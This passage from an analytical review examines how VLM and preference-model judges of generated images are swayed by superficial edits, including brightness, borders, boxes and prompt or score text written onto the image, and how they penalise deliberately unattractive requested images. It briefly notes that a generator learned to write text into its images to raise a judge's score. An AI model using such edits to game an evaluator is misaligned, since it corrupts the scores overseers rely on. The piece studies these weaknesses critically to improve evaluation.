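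Hwang and colleagues found that changing the brightness of images raised GPT-4.1's average score for pictures of people by 4.2%, from 1.65 to 1.72, but did not change its average for outdoor scenes. Gamma correction had effects of about the same size. The largest average gain from either edit was 0.20 points out of 5, for LLaVA-OneVision.

The judges do not always favor brighter images. Hwang and colleagues tried 16 brightness factors, from 0.9 (slightly darker) to 2.3 (much brighter), and kept the one that raised a judge's average score the most in each domain. They list the winning factors for eight judges, and 6 of the 40 darkened the image.

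The beauty filter did not consistently raise or lower scores. Average scores rose for five of the nine judges and fell for four, with changes ranging from an 8.3% drop for GPT-4o to a 3.8% rise for LLaVA-1.5. Three of the four open models scored filtered faces higher, but only by 0.02 to 0.07 points, and the fourth scored them 0.15 points lower. This is weak support for Hwang and colleagues' claim that most of the open models markedly prefer filtered faces. The filter also comes from GFPGAN, a tool for restoring degraded photographs of faces, so edits meant to change attractiveness are a better test of a bias towards beauty.

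None of these edits looks much like what "octane render" does to a picture, and Hwang and colleagues did not vary colour saturation or sharpness. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) has some evidence on both. It measures which image statistics correlate with five VLMs' ratings of photo quality when human ratings of the same photos are held constant. It then does the same for a probe, a simple predictor that reads the model's internal state instead of its written answer. In all five models, the written ratings were more positively associated with colourfulness than the probe's ratings were, and less positively associated with sharpness. In one of the two photo collections, human ratings had almost no correlation with colourfulness (−0.02) but a correlation of 0.60 with sharpness.

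On four of the five models, the answers also favoured photographs that score well on the LAION aesthetic predictor, with correlations of 0.29 to 0.36, against 0.11 to 0.22 for the probe. This suggests that a VLM's answers about technical quality partly reflect an image's appeal. However, *Lost in Read-out* presents the analysis as exploratory, and the analysis compares different photographs, so something else that tends to accompany vivid colour could be responsible. A simple test would be to raise the saturation of a generated image and score it again.

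### Text, borders and boxes

The biggest effects in FRAME came from writing the whole instruction on the image, a change unrelated to beauty. It raised the average score from every judge in every domain (45 of 45 cases). LLaVA-1.5 was the most affected, going from 0.83 to 1.74 on animals and from 1.11 to 2.30 on indoor scenes. The increases were much smaller for GPT-4.1, between 4.0% and 7.0%, and ranged from 1.6% to 12.7% for o3. A generator could learn to do this too, and at least one has learned to write text into its images while training on a judge's scores.

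Less informative text had a smaller effect. A single keyword raised average scores by 0.04 to 0.22 points, depending on the judge. The words "Reference Image" raised LLaVA-1.5's average by 0.28 points but lowered GPT-4o's average in all five domains.

Plain black borders are harder to explain, since they contain no information. They raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score for indoor scenes from 1.38 to 1.61, the largest effect of any single edit on that judge. Hwang and colleagues suggest that a border makes the subject seem more central. But borders lowered GPT-4o's scores for images of people by 6.1% and raised its scores for indoor scenes by 13.7%, so this explanation, if it is right, doesn't apply everywhere.

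The boxes raised GPT-4o's average score from 1.14 to 2.05 on indoor scenes, from 1.14 to 1.70 on people and from 0.67 to 1.19 on animals. GPT-4o-mini was nearly as sensitive to them, while scores from Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision fell slightly. On illustrations, the boxes made little difference to most judges, though GPT-4.1-mini's average fell by 8.0%.

Hwang and colleagues interpret this as a judge taking the box as a sign that the object is present and correct, even when its form or number is wrong. The boxes may instead have helped GPT-4o see the objects. FRAME's instructions often specify counts, such as three black pianos, and an outline around each piano makes counting easier. The human average for indoor scenes was 2.48 on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 1.85 on the judges' scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o's average was 0.71 below that without the boxes and 0.20 above it with them, so the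 boxes moved its average closer to the human one.

An average can move closer to the human average while the individual scores get worse. Checking whether GPT-4o's scores correlate better or worse with the human ones once the boxes are there would settle the question. Hwang and colleagues have the human scores, but they explicitly leave out correlations between judges and people because they were studying robustness. Until someone calculates those correlations, the largest single number for GPT-4o in the study is evidence that boxes change its scores a great deal, and weaker evidence that they make its scores wrong.

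### How much of this could be chance

Hwang and colleagues conclude that every judge they tested is vulnerable. They measure vulnerability by success rate, the share of combinations of domain and edit in which the edited images score higher on average than the originals, by any amount. The lowest rates were 64.71% for GPT-4o-mini (22 of 34 combinations) and 67.65% for GPT-4o (23 of 34).

If the edits had no effect and the averages varied only by chance, about half of them would still rise, so 22 or 23 out of 34 is not very impressive. Half is also too low a baseline, because Hwang and colleagues searched for the best settings. The text could go in five positions, and they report the position with the largest gain. Suppose that the text has no effect and all six averages, the original and the five edited ones, vary at random in the same way. The original would be the highest only one time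 in six, so the best position would show a gain 83% of the time.

The same reasoning gives 88% for the borders, which came in seven widths, and 94% for brightness and gamma, which had 16 factors each. Boxes and the beauty filter had no settings to search over, so they stay at 50%. Averaged over the 34 combinations, edits that do nothing would succeed about 82% of the time. This figure is rough because the search may have skipped some settings and similar edits tend to move a score together, which brings it down towards 50%. But the success rates for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o are well below 82%, so several of the edits probably lowered their scores. LLaVA-1.5's average rose in 33 of the 34 combinations, often by a lot.

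The paper reports no significance tests, so the reader has to go by the size of each effect. GPT-4.1's average gain from brightness was 0.07 over 100 images. If the change varied across images with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of that average would be 0.05, and the gain could easily be noise even before accounting for the search. GPT-4o's gain of 0.91 from boxes is much less likely to be noise, because even a standard deviation of 2 would give a standard error of only 0.2, and there was no search.

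The strong version of the claim holds for writing the whole instruction on the image and, with some judges, for adding boxes. The study shows at most a slight effect for brightness, gamma and the beauty filter.

### Comparisons and combined edits

Hwang and colleagues tested whether ranking two images is safer than grading one, as might be expected when the same judge sees both. They generated a second image for each instruction and had GPT-4.1-mini choose between the two, once in each order. They then wrote the instruction on the first image of each pair and repeated the comparison.

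For pictures of people, the first image's share of wins rose from 19.5% to 27.0%, while the second image's share fell from 25.0% to 23.0%. The rest were ties. For indoor scenes, the first image's share rose from 31.0% to 33.5%, while the second's fell from 33.5% to 33.0%. Both shifts were modest, but they reversed which set of images won overall, which could matter on a leaderboard where two generators are nearly level. Hwang and colleagues did not try any of the aesthetic edits in this test.

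They also tried every combination of two and three edits on GPT-4.1-mini and kept the strongest in each domain. They say that combining edits makes the judge more vulnerable, but the gains over a single edit are small:

| Domain | Original | Best single edit | Best pair | Best three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.55 | 1.68 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Animals | 1.02 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| Illustrations | 1.51 | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.54 |
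| Indoor scenes | 1.38 | 1.61 | 1.69 | 1.70 |
| Outdoor scenes | 2.71 | 2.79 | 2.82 | 2.80 |

With this many combinations, the best one will usually look a little better than the best single edit just by luck. The only gain that seems worth noticing came from combining a border with the instruction in the indoor scenes. In three of the five domains, the best combination of three did worse than the best pair.

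### Telling the judge to ignore the edit

The easiest defence is to warn the judge. Hwang and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-4.1-mini to disregard superficial or stylistic changes that don't affect how well the image matches the instruction, but it made almost no difference. Averaged over four domains, the border raised the score by 10.4% without the warning and 10.1% with it. The increase from brightness went from 5.9% to 6.2%, and the increase from the written instruction went from 5.8% to 5.3%.

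Hwang and colleagues chose the edit settings using the ordinary prompt, then reused them with the warning. If the original gains had come from picking settings that scored well by chance, they should have shrunk under the new prompt. They didn't, so GPT-4.1-mini's small gains from borders and brightness are probably real, at least on these images.

A more specific warning worked better. When the prompt named and defined the edit that the image might have undergone, the effect fell to 5.6% for the border, 0.8% for brightness and 1.4% for the written instruction. It became negative for "Reference Image" (−2.6%) and the boxes (−4.1%). However, the person writing the prompt would need to know in advance which edit to expect. It is also unclear whether the judge learned to ignore the edit or just gave lower scores to any image that the prompt described as possibly altered. Testing each warning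 on untouched images too would show which. Hwang and colleagues report only one average score for the original images under this prompt, 1.33, although the prompt's wording differs for each edit.

Asking the judge to reason step by step before scoring barely reduced the border's effect in points, from 0.14 to 0.13. The effect fell more as a percentage, from 10.4% to 7.4%, mostly because reasoning raised the judge's scores in general, with the average for the original images rising from 1.36 to 1.72. The boxes lowered the score by 1.0% without reasoning but raised it by 4.1% with reasoning. Hwang and colleagues think the boxes direct the model's attention to the objects while it reasons, which would also fit the idea that the boxes help it count.

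### Writing the score on the image

No one seems to have published a repeat of the FRAME tests with judges released in 2026. The closest study, Shalankin's *Don't Look at the Numbers* (2026), includes the newer open models Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B. Shalankin wrote "Rate this image as N/10" on 700 street photographs from 14 cities, with N set to 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. Six VLMs then rated the visual appeal of each image from 0 to 10.

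The number on the image affected all six models' scores. Shalankin measures this effect by the share of the variation in a model's scores that the number accounts for, which was 77% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 18% for Gemma-4-E4B. Given a plain request for a score, Qwen3-VL-8B returned the number on the image whenever it was 2, 4, 6 or 8. Gemma-4-E4B's ratings moved by 0.63 points on average.

Unlike the FRAME study, this one includes significance tests. For the three models that also rated the clean photographs, the shifts were significant for every number and both prompt styles (p < 0.001). Shalankin did not search for the most damaging position either, and placed the text at random.

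Obedience to an instruction doesn't fully explain why the models misjudge the photograph, because text that gives no order also affects their scores. Shalankin tried three other wordings on three of the models. "Score: 8/10", which isn't an instruction, was the most effective, and "Another person rated this 8/10" was generally the weakest. A bare "8/10" had no significant effect on Gemma-4-E4B. That model's resistance doesn't come from failing to read the text, because a simple classifier could recover the number from its internal state with 99.98% accuracy. Asking the models to analyse the image step by step before answering did not remove the effect, which agrees with what Hwang and colleagues found for GPT-4.1-mini.

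On Qwen3-VL-4B, the numbers shifted the score by an average of 2.09 points, compared with 0.85 for blur and compression. Shalankin's summary describes this as 2.5 times the effect of severe damage to the image, which overstates the result because the 0.85 includes mild damage. The strongest blur, which made the photographs nearly unrecognisable, lowered the score by 2.15 points, about as much as the numbers moved it. Moderate compression raised the score, by 0.69 points at one setting. The images were photographs with no prompt to match, so the result may not fully carry over to judges of generated images.

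### What judges fail to notice

Optimising a generator against a judge creates two problems. Some edits raise the score, and some damage goes unpenalised, so the generator can let that part of the image get worse without lowering the score. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2026) studied which image qualities VLM judges can recognise. More than 40 AI researchers compared pairs of images from 14 open generators, rating each pair overall and on six attributes, and five VLMs did the same. The two best VLMs' ratings correlated with the human ratings as follows.

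| Attribute | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Requested objects present | 0.501 | 0.467 |
| Composition | 0.467 | 0.397 |
| Anatomy | 0.398 | 0.390 |
| Aesthetics | 0.376 | 0.338 |
| Artefacts | 0.349 | 0.361 |
| Style | 0.337 | 0.336 |
| Overall | 0.461 | 0.407 |

Both models did best at checking whether the requested objects were present. This was the only attribute that had little to do with people's overall ratings, while aesthetics mattered a lot. PickScore gives only an overall score, which had a correlation of 0.498 with the human ratings, slightly higher than GPT-4o's.

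Only one person rated each pair, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between raters, though probably not most of it. When Parthasarathy and colleagues compared part of their data with ratings from college students, the correlations were between 0.75 and 0.88.

They then made simpler tests, each about one attribute. For anatomy, they rendered a 3D model of a human body with its joints in either normal or impossible positions and asked whether the body was correct. A human evaluator got 78.2% right, while GPT-4o got 51.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 52.0%. Guessing would get 50%. One reason for the low scores was that the VLMs mistook energetic but possible poses, such as running or kicking a ball, for impossible ones. Having them write out the joint angles first did not help, although the angles they gave were reasonable. A model trained specifically for this test reached only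 57.6%.

GPT-4o did better on the other tests. It scored 75.2% at judging whether one object was above, below or beside another, compared with 99% for the human. It scored 61.8% at recognising one of six styles, compared with 79% for the human. The aesthetics test is less informative about taste because its correct answers came from another model, AesExpert, rather than from people. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with AesExpert's at 0.583, and the human's at 0.671.

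These VLMs are from 2024, and newer ones may well be better at anatomy. But *ImagenWorld* (2026) compared a VLM judge with human ratings on four criteria and found a similar weakness. The judge agreed with people most on relevance to the prompt. On artefacts, it agreed with people less than they agreed with each other, and it was too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text and misaligned layouts.

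## Prompts that ask for an unattractive image

Hwang and colleagues told the judges in FRAME to consider quality as well as relevance, which could justify rewarding better lighting. That justification doesn't apply when the user asks for bad lighting. If the prompt describes a blurred street under dull grey light, a crisp and sunny street is the wrong answer, however attractive it looks. A judge's choice between an image that
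 matches the prompt and a more attractive one that doesn't therefore shows whether it gives more weight to the prompt or to aesthetics.

Guo, Qian and colleagues ran this test on preference models and image generators in *Aesthetic Alignment Risks Assimilation* (2025). They focus on users who want an ugly image for a reason, such as satire, protest art or a technical purpose. They later presented the work at ICML, a machine-learning conference, as the position paper *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026), which argues for a view as well as reporting experiments.

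### How the test works

Guo and colleagues began with 300 captions from COCO, which Ba and colleagues also used. They took their list of ways an image can look bad from VisionReward, a judge that rates separate qualities of an image and combines the ratings into one score. VisionReward's human labellers had worked from a written description of a bad image for each quality. Guo and colleagues selected 12 of these qualities, including clarity, lighting, colour, realism of detail, emotion and the prominence of the main object.

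Two to four dimensions were drawn at random for each caption. Qwen3-VL-235B, a large open VLM, then rewrote the caption to ask for the corresponding flaws. Ten generators each made two images per caption, one from the plain caption (the ordinary image) and one from the rewritten prompt (the requested image).

A judge then scores both images against both texts, which gives four scores per pair. *aas benchmark 2*, a data file closely related to the one Guo and colleagues name as the paper's, lists these scores for individual pairs. One caption is "A person throws a frisbee on the field." The rewritten prompt puts the person on "a desolate field under a gray, oppressive sky" and asks for loneliness and anxiety. Two judges scored the pair as follows.

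| Judge and image | Scored against the plain caption | Scored against the rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv3, ordinary image | 11.21 | 12.59 |
| HPSv3, requested image | −2.48 | 7.40 |
| ImageReward, ordinary image | 0.84 | −0.31 |
| ImageReward, requested image | −0.28 | 1.50 |

The right-hand column is the test, because the requested image should score higher there. ImageReward scores it 1.81 points higher than the other image, but HPSv3 scores it 5.19 points lower, which under the Bradley-Terry rule amounts to a near-certain preference for the wrong image.

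HPSv3's scores do depend on the prompt. The gloomy picture gains almost 10 points when the prompt specifies gloom, while the ordinary one gains only 1.4. Most of the first 16 pairs in the file show a similar pattern. Excluding one pair with a blank image, the ordinary image leads by an average of 9.7 points with the plain caption and 2.4 points with the rewritten prompt. The rewritten prompt therefore removes about three quarters of HPSv3's preference for the ordinary image, but the ordinary image usually still scores higher.

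### Which judges followed the prompt

For the full test, Guo and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-235B to pick the image in each pair that better matched the rewritten prompt. They dropped the ties and counted how often each judge picked the same image. CLIP-L and BLIP-L are versions of CLIP and BLIP without preference training, HPS is the first version of that judge, and MPS is another preference model.

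| Judge | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | 0.965 | 0.888 |
| CLIP-L | 0.913 | 0.810 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.853 | not given |
| PickScore | 0.851 | 0.713 |
| HPS | 0.835 | 0.650 |
| ImageReward | 0.762 | 0.709 |
| MPS | 0.706 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.565 | 0.534 |
| HPSv3 | 0.381 | 0.385 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference models do very badly at this task. That is true of HPSv3, which does worse than a coin toss, and of HPSv2.1, which barely beats one. It is hard to say of PickScore, which follows the prompt about as often as GPT-5-Chat does. (GPT-5-Chat's figure is a little harsh, because Guo and colleagues counted its ties as votes for the ordinary image.)

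The accuracies are less impressive than they look, though, because the requested image is the right answer in most pairs. The paper also reports F1 scores, and these let us work out roughly how many. If h is the share of pairs in which a judge correctly picks the requested image, and e is the share it gets wrong, then

F1 = 2h / (2h + e)

CLIP-L's F1 of 0.954 and error rate of 0.087 give an h of about 0.90, so the requested image must be right in at least roughly 90% of pairs. The same calculation for ImageReward gives an upper limit of about 94%. BLIP-L's F1 of 0.972 does not fit these shares, so that row may contain a mistake or come from a different set of pairs.

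A judge that always picked the requested image, without looking at either picture, would score about 0.9, which is better than PickScore and GPT-5-Chat and about the same as CLIP-L.

The AUROC column gives the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a judge leans further towards the requested image in a pair where that image is the better match than in a pair where it isn't. A judge that always leans the same way scores 0.5, as does one that guesses. PickScore and ImageReward are nearly equal, at 0.71, although PickScore is nine points more accurate. Both have some ability to tell when the generator delivered what the prompt asked for, while MPS and HPSv2.1 have little. These estimates are rough, however. If the test used 300 pairs from a single generator, the ordinary image would be the right answer in only 20 to 30 of them.

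HPSv3's AUROC of 0.385 is the most informative result in the table. When a generator ignores the request for blur and mud, the requested image looks fairly nice, and when the generator obeys, the image looks bad. A judge that went purely by looks would therefore tend to favor the requested image exactly when that image failed to follow the prompt, and its AUROC would fall below 0.5, as HPSv3's does.

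### Why the base models did better

PickScore and HPSv2.1 are CLIP models further trained on human choices, and ImageReward starts from BLIP. It is odd that the extra training makes a judge worse at picking the image the prompt describes.

The complexity of the rewritten prompts can't fully explain the bias. The prompts are long, and some ask for four kinds of damage at once, but Guo and colleagues included CLIP-L and BLIP-L to check whether small models could handle them, and both do well. They conclude that the preference training caused the bias. This seems plausible, because ordinary preference data contain few prompts where the winning image ought to be ugly, so a model can predict nearly all the choices without learning that exception.

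CLIP-L may get some pairs right for a reason unrelated to the request, since CLIP tends to give lower scores to richly detailed images and many of the requested images are blurred, empty or flat. CLIP-L's AUROC of 0.810 doesn't rule this out, because a judge that only penalized detail would favor the requested image most strongly when the generator had removed the detail, which is also when the requested image is the right answer. Scoring the same two images against the plain caption with CLIP-L would show how much this matters.

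HPSv3 is also a separate case because it is built on a VLM rather than on CLIP or BLIP. To show that preference training ruined its ability to do the task, one would have to run the same test on that VLM before the training. GPT-5-Chat's result shows that a VLM can do the task, but GPT-5-Chat is a different and probably much larger model.

### Can we trust the reference labels?

The results above all depend on Qwen3-VL-235B's judgments of which image fits better, and the same model wrote the prompts. Guo and colleagues compared its judgments with those of 18 people, who each labelled ten items from a set of 40. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.80. With ties removed, the model and the people agreed 92.3% of the time.

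People agreed well with Qwen3-VL-235B, but the check covered only 40 items and left out images that might upset the participants, probably including some of the emotional ones. If the measured agreement is accurate, the order at the top of the table is also uncertain. BLIP-L agrees with Qwen3-VL-235B in 96.5% of pairs, more often than people did, so some of the gap between BLIP-L and PickScore could come from errors in the labels. Labelling errors could not plausibly explain HPSv3's poor result.

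The pair with the blank image appears to be mislabelled. The prompt asked for a distorted, ugly-coloured scene of a boy swinging a bat, and the generator returned a solid blue image. A written check in *aas benchmark 2* records that neither boy nor bat is visible and gives the image 0 for its main content, yet the reference column seems to name it as the better match. BLIP and HPSv3 both chose the ordinary picture of a boy, which is wrong under that label. If the final data contain a few more pairs like this, HPSv3's true accuracy is slightly higher than 0.381.

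### Sad faces, blurred photographs and old paintings

A judge's bias against blur and noise may be easier to excuse than a bias against sadness, because blur and noise are flaws in most pictures. In a test reported in a poster, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited faces to show different emotions and asked each judge to choose between a face showing the emotion in the prompt and a happy face.

| Judge | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
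|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| HPSv2 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| ImageReward | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.77 |
| HPSv3 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

When the prompt asked for anger, HPSv3 chose the happy face 81% of the time. For one face on the poster, it scored the happy version 14.60, the sad version 12.80, the angry version 11.40 and the afraid version 10.60. BLIP's high accuracy means that at least anger and sadness were usually recognisable. Alternatively, HPSv3 may have penalised small defects that the editing left in the negative faces. Editing an angry face into a happy one would test this.

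Guo and colleagues also collected 2,928 real photographs whose blur, darkness or strangeness was an artistic choice. According to the poster's summary, HPSv3 prefers clean but wrong images by 5.9 points, but the summary doesn't specify whether this figure comes from the photographs or the generated pairs. The poster shows a few of the photographs with their scores, including −8.64 for one with a painterly blur and −8.59 for one of ghostly horses. It labels these scores as ImageReward's, probably by mistake. The paper's project page labels the scores for its selection of such photographs as HPSv3's, and ImageReward gave even the solid blue image −2.25, well above the scores of these two photographs. If the poster's scores do come from HPSv3, it rates the blurred photograph about as low as the blue image, which it gave −8.00 and −10.25 against the two texts.

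The paintings are the most striking examples but weaker evidence. HPSv3 gives Munch's *The Scream* 5.23 and Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté* 1.73, although the text for the Matisse explicitly specified Fauvism, the movement the painting helped to start. Nano Banana, an image generator from Google, averages 12.1 on the plain captions, with a standard deviation of 2.98. Three works from LAPIS, a collection of artworks with aesthetic ratings, get −1.25, −3.21 and −4.28. Guo and colleagues also scored about 10,000 works from LAPIS, and some judges rated these lower than images from DALL-E mini, a crude early generator.

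HPSv3's scores are strictly comparable only between images for the same prompt. In *aas benchmark 2*, HPSv3 gives 7.41 to the ordinary image of motorcycle racers and 15.64 to the ordinary image of a parked motorbike, though both come from the same generator and neither prompt is unusual. The Matisse scores low even allowing for this variation, but *The Scream* is only about two points below the racers. It would be fairer to compare each painting's score with that of a glossy generated picture for the same description.

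HPSv3 also learned mainly from photographs and generated images, so it may simply be unable to judge oil paintings well. Guo and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the harm is the same either way, because a generator trained on these scores will learn to avoid such styles. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the low scores come from a bias toward polished images or from unfamiliarity, and the two might need different remedies.

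### Which generators delivered the unattractive image

The same prompts can test how far a generator moves away from the conventional look when the user asks it to. HPSv3's bias is useful here. Guo and colleagues scored the ordinary and requested images against the plain caption, so a large fall in score means that the generator made a less pretty image. Since a blank image would also produce a large fall, they used BLIP to check that the requested image still matched the rewritten prompt. The table's scores for ordinary images are calculated by adding back the change they report.

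| Generator | HPSv3, ordinary image | HPSv3, requested image | Change | BLIP match, requested image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev | 12.24 | 9.07 | −3.17 | 0.893 |
| DanceFlux | 13.89 | 12.78 | −1.11 | 0.813 |
| PrefFlux | 12.98 | 10.21 | −2.77 | 0.917 |
| FLUX Krea | 12.08 | 7.71 | −4.37 | 0.950 |
| SDXL | 8.48 | 4.44 | −4.04 | 0.915 |
| Playground 2.5 | 11.30 | 7.13 | −4.17 | 0.912 |
| SD3.5 Medium | 11.71 | 6.54 | −5.18 | 0.938 |
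| SD3.5 Medium, trained on GenEval | 11.48 | 6.55 | −4.93 | 0.958 |
| SD3.5 Medium, trained on PickScore | 13.46 | 10.68 | −2.78 | 0.942 |
| Nano Banana | 12.09 | 2.74 | −9.35 | 0.957 |

DanceFlux is FLUX.1-dev fine-tuned with reinforcement learning on two scores, HPSv2.1 and CLIP. Its requested images score higher on HPSv3 than the ordinary images of most other generators, but its BLIP match is the lowest in the table. According to Qwen3-VL-235B's labels, about 64% of its requested images fit the rewritten prompt no better than the corresponding ordinary images did. The CLIP part of the reward was meant to keep images faithful to their prompts, but it wasn't enough for prompts like these.

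The poster adds socially critical prompts on subjects such as war, pollution and censorship. Guo and colleagues describe DanceFlux's images as sanitised and say that FLUX Krea's images keep the criticism. HPSv3 scored the DanceFlux image higher in all 20 pairs.

FLUX Krea has also had preference training, yet it moves further from the conventional look than FLUX.1-dev. Its makers trained it towards their own team's taste instead of a general average, partly to get rid of the typical AI look. They also started from an earlier, rawer FLUX model instead of FLUX.1-dev. Guo and colleagues mention both facts as possible reasons for the difference, but the comparison can't separate their effects.

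Guo and colleagues use Playground 2.5 as their example of an SDXL-type generator with heavy aesthetic training, but these columns don't show that the training made it follow prompts less well. It changes slightly more than SDXL and has almost the same BLIP match. Its requested images score 2.7 points higher than SDXL's, but its ordinary images also score higher, by 2.8 points. Guo and colleagues attribute Playground's larger change to SDXL's poor starting quality, which may be part of the reason.

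Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium allows a cleaner comparison because two versions were trained by the same method on different rewards. Training on GenEval, a benchmark that checks whether the requested objects, colours and counts are present, changed the generator's behaviour here very little. Training on PickScore reduced the fall in HPSv3 from 5.18 points to 2.78. This is a little surprising, because PickScore itself picks the requested image in most of these pairs. A likely reason is that most training prompts are ordinary ones, for which prettier pictures score higher, and the generator then also makes prettier pictures when a prompt asks for the opposite. The BLIP match hardly changed, so the images probably became less ugly without losing the requested content.

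Guo and colleagues could not fix the random starting noise because Nano Banana doesn't allow it, so part of each difference between two images is due to chance. This makes the averages less precise but shouldn't favour one generator. They report p-values below 0.00001 for most comparisons between a base generator and its aesthetically trained version.

Nano Banana does best by a wide margin. Its ordinary images are as polished as FLUX Krea's, but when a prompt asks for an unattractive image, its score falls by more than 9 points and the image still matches the prompt. This shows that a generator can make attractive images by default and unattractive ones when asked. Google hasn't released the model, so outsiders can't say what in its training is responsible.

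### The dispute over one standard of beauty

Guo and colleagues concede that HPSv3 and the other judges may have done what their makers promised, which was to identify images people like. They object to the task itself, and argue that the better a judge performs it, the more problems it causes.

This concession affects how to read the 38%. The reference labels mark which image fits the prompt, but HPSv3's annotators also considered how good the images looked. Perhaps many of them would also have picked the sunny frisbee player over the lonely one. If so, HPSv3 predicts its annotators' choices correctly but is still the wrong judge for a user who asked for loneliness. Testing this would require showing these pairs to people under the instructions HPSv3's annotators received.

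One argument against a universal standard is that a judge trained on pooled choices learns an average taste, which belongs to no particular person. Guo and colleagues say this average should not override the preferences of the user who typed the prompt. They add that it may reflect the interests of developers, who have reputations to protect, and the narrow backgrounds of the people who supplied the data. They also worry about what they call toxic positivity. If generated faces keep coming out happy, people may come to see sadness and fear as faults, although both have uses, such as warning of danger or prompting sympathy.

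The poster describes two ways the bias toward glossy pictures could reinforce itself. A user who keeps getting glossy pictures may stop asking for anything else. Glossy pictures also fill people's feeds and shape what they like, and their choices then become training data for the next judge. The experiments look at single requests, so they provide no direct evidence for either loop.

Much of the argument also rests on art history. Critics once thought Fauvism and Expressionism ugly, and Dada used ugliness deliberately to confront the First World War. *We Built a Salon, We Called It Alignment*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues that a judge trained on Parisian taste of the 1860s would have scored Manet's *Olympia* below an average academic painting, accurately reflecting public opinion at the time. The example is good, but it relies on hindsight. Most pictures that people dislike stay disliked,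 and a judge that gave them all high scores would be no better at identifying the few that will later be admired. In *Aesthetic Value and the AI Alignment Problem*, the philosopher Helliwell (2024) asks more generally whether AI systems should fully share human aesthetic values.

One defense of preference training is that a company has to choose some default, and one that pleases most people is sensible. Another is that blur and noise are technical faults that most customers are glad to be rid of. Guo and colleagues respond that a minority with unusual needs shouldn't lose out to the majority. They also say that only clarity, among their 12 dimensions, could count as a technical fault, that photographers use blur on purpose too, and that nobody would accept a photo editor that refused to blur a picture. A third defense is that preference training keeps users safe. They accept this for images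 that incite or discriminate, but say that a gloomy field harms no one.

The reply about defaults seems correct for a prompt that says nothing about style. Someone who types "a dog in a park" probably wants a nice picture, so a judge that scores nice pictures higher will usually be right. The reply doesn't work for the prompts in this test, because a default applies only when the user hasn't said what the picture should look like, and here the user has. Nano Banana's results suggest that the conflict is avoidable in practice. So the disagreement may be about how clearly a user has to ask. A prompt for a photograph of a funeral, for example, doesn't mention dull light or sad faces, but a bright and cheerful picture would still be wrong.

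It is harder to say how often this affects real users, because the rewritten prompts take their wording from a guide for labelling bad images. One asks for a woman on the phone in colours that are "clashing, overexposed, and muddy" in an image that also "feels dark". Another asks for a bus whose realism is "inauthentic even when scaled down". An artist would be unlikely to write either. Repeating the test on prompts from people who really wanted a bleak or ugly picture would give a better idea of how much this affects them.

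## Human ratings and the judges trained on them

A judge that over-rewards surface appeal may have learned this bias from the people who labelled its training data. If so, training it on more labels of the same kind would only make it match their bias more closely.

### What raters have to decide

Dataset makers give their raters different tasks, as Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett point out in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's training data, shows users two images with the instruction "Click the image you personally prefer." HPSv2's raters ranked several images at once, and their instructions mixed personal aesthetic appeal with image quality and prompt match. ImageReward's raters ranked images by prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, but first they had to write descriptions and give numerical ratings.

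The raters differ too. Wu and colleagues used ordinary annotators rather than experts for HPSv2, while Ma and colleagues were more selective for HPSv3. Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images, with what Ma and colleagues call an 80% convergence rate. Candidate annotators then had to judge at least 16 of 20 pairs from that set correctly.

Someone who guesses passes this test about 0.6% of the time, so it should keep out careless raters. But it also keeps out careful raters whose taste differs from the artists'. A rater who agrees with the artists' verdict on 70% of pairs passes 24% of the time, and one who agrees on 80% passes 63%. If the convergence rate means that a typical artist agreed with the verdict on 80% of pairs, over a third of the artists would fail the test.

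Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair, and Ma and colleagues kept a pair for training only if "inter-annotator confidence" exceeded 95%. If confidence means the share of annotators who picked the winner, a single dissenter would remove a pair, because 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%. If it refers to a statistical test, roughly 8 votes out of 9 or 14 out of 19 would be enough. For pairs from Midjourney, Ma and colleagues instead used the choices that Midjourney's users had already made on Discord. They ended up with 1.17 million pairs.

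Dropping disputed pairs removes many mistakes, but it strengthens any taste that most raters share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two portraits are equally good and that 70% of people would pick the one with the more attractive face. With one rating per pair, the attractive face is preferred 70% of the time. If each pair gets nine ratings and only unanimous pairs are kept, about 4% of the pairs survive, and the attractive face is preferred in all but one in 2,000 of them. A judge trained on those pairs learns a near-certain preference from people who had only a moderate one. The spread that HPSv3 outputs with each score can't correct much of this, since the filter has already removed most of the disagreement.

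The filter may also remove unusual pictures. Taylor and colleagues cite an older study of an online photo contest, in which the photographs voters disagreed about most tended to be unconventional.

### People ranked attractive faces higher

Mannering and colleagues tested whether raters have such a shared taste for attractive faces. They recruited 51 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and kept 47. Each person ranked 20 sets of four faces. One version of the instructions asked for a ranking by "image fidelity/quality" and the other by "aesthetic preference". Both versions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

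The main analysis uses only the two real photographs in each set, so differences between real and generated images can't affect it. Mannering and colleagues subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged these differences for each participant. The averages tended to be above zero whether participants were instructed to rank by fidelity (p = 0.0018) or by aesthetic preference (p = 0.0006). Faces that people rated as trustworthy also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker. Many of the faces were celebrities, so familiarity could have affected the rankings, but it made no significant difference.

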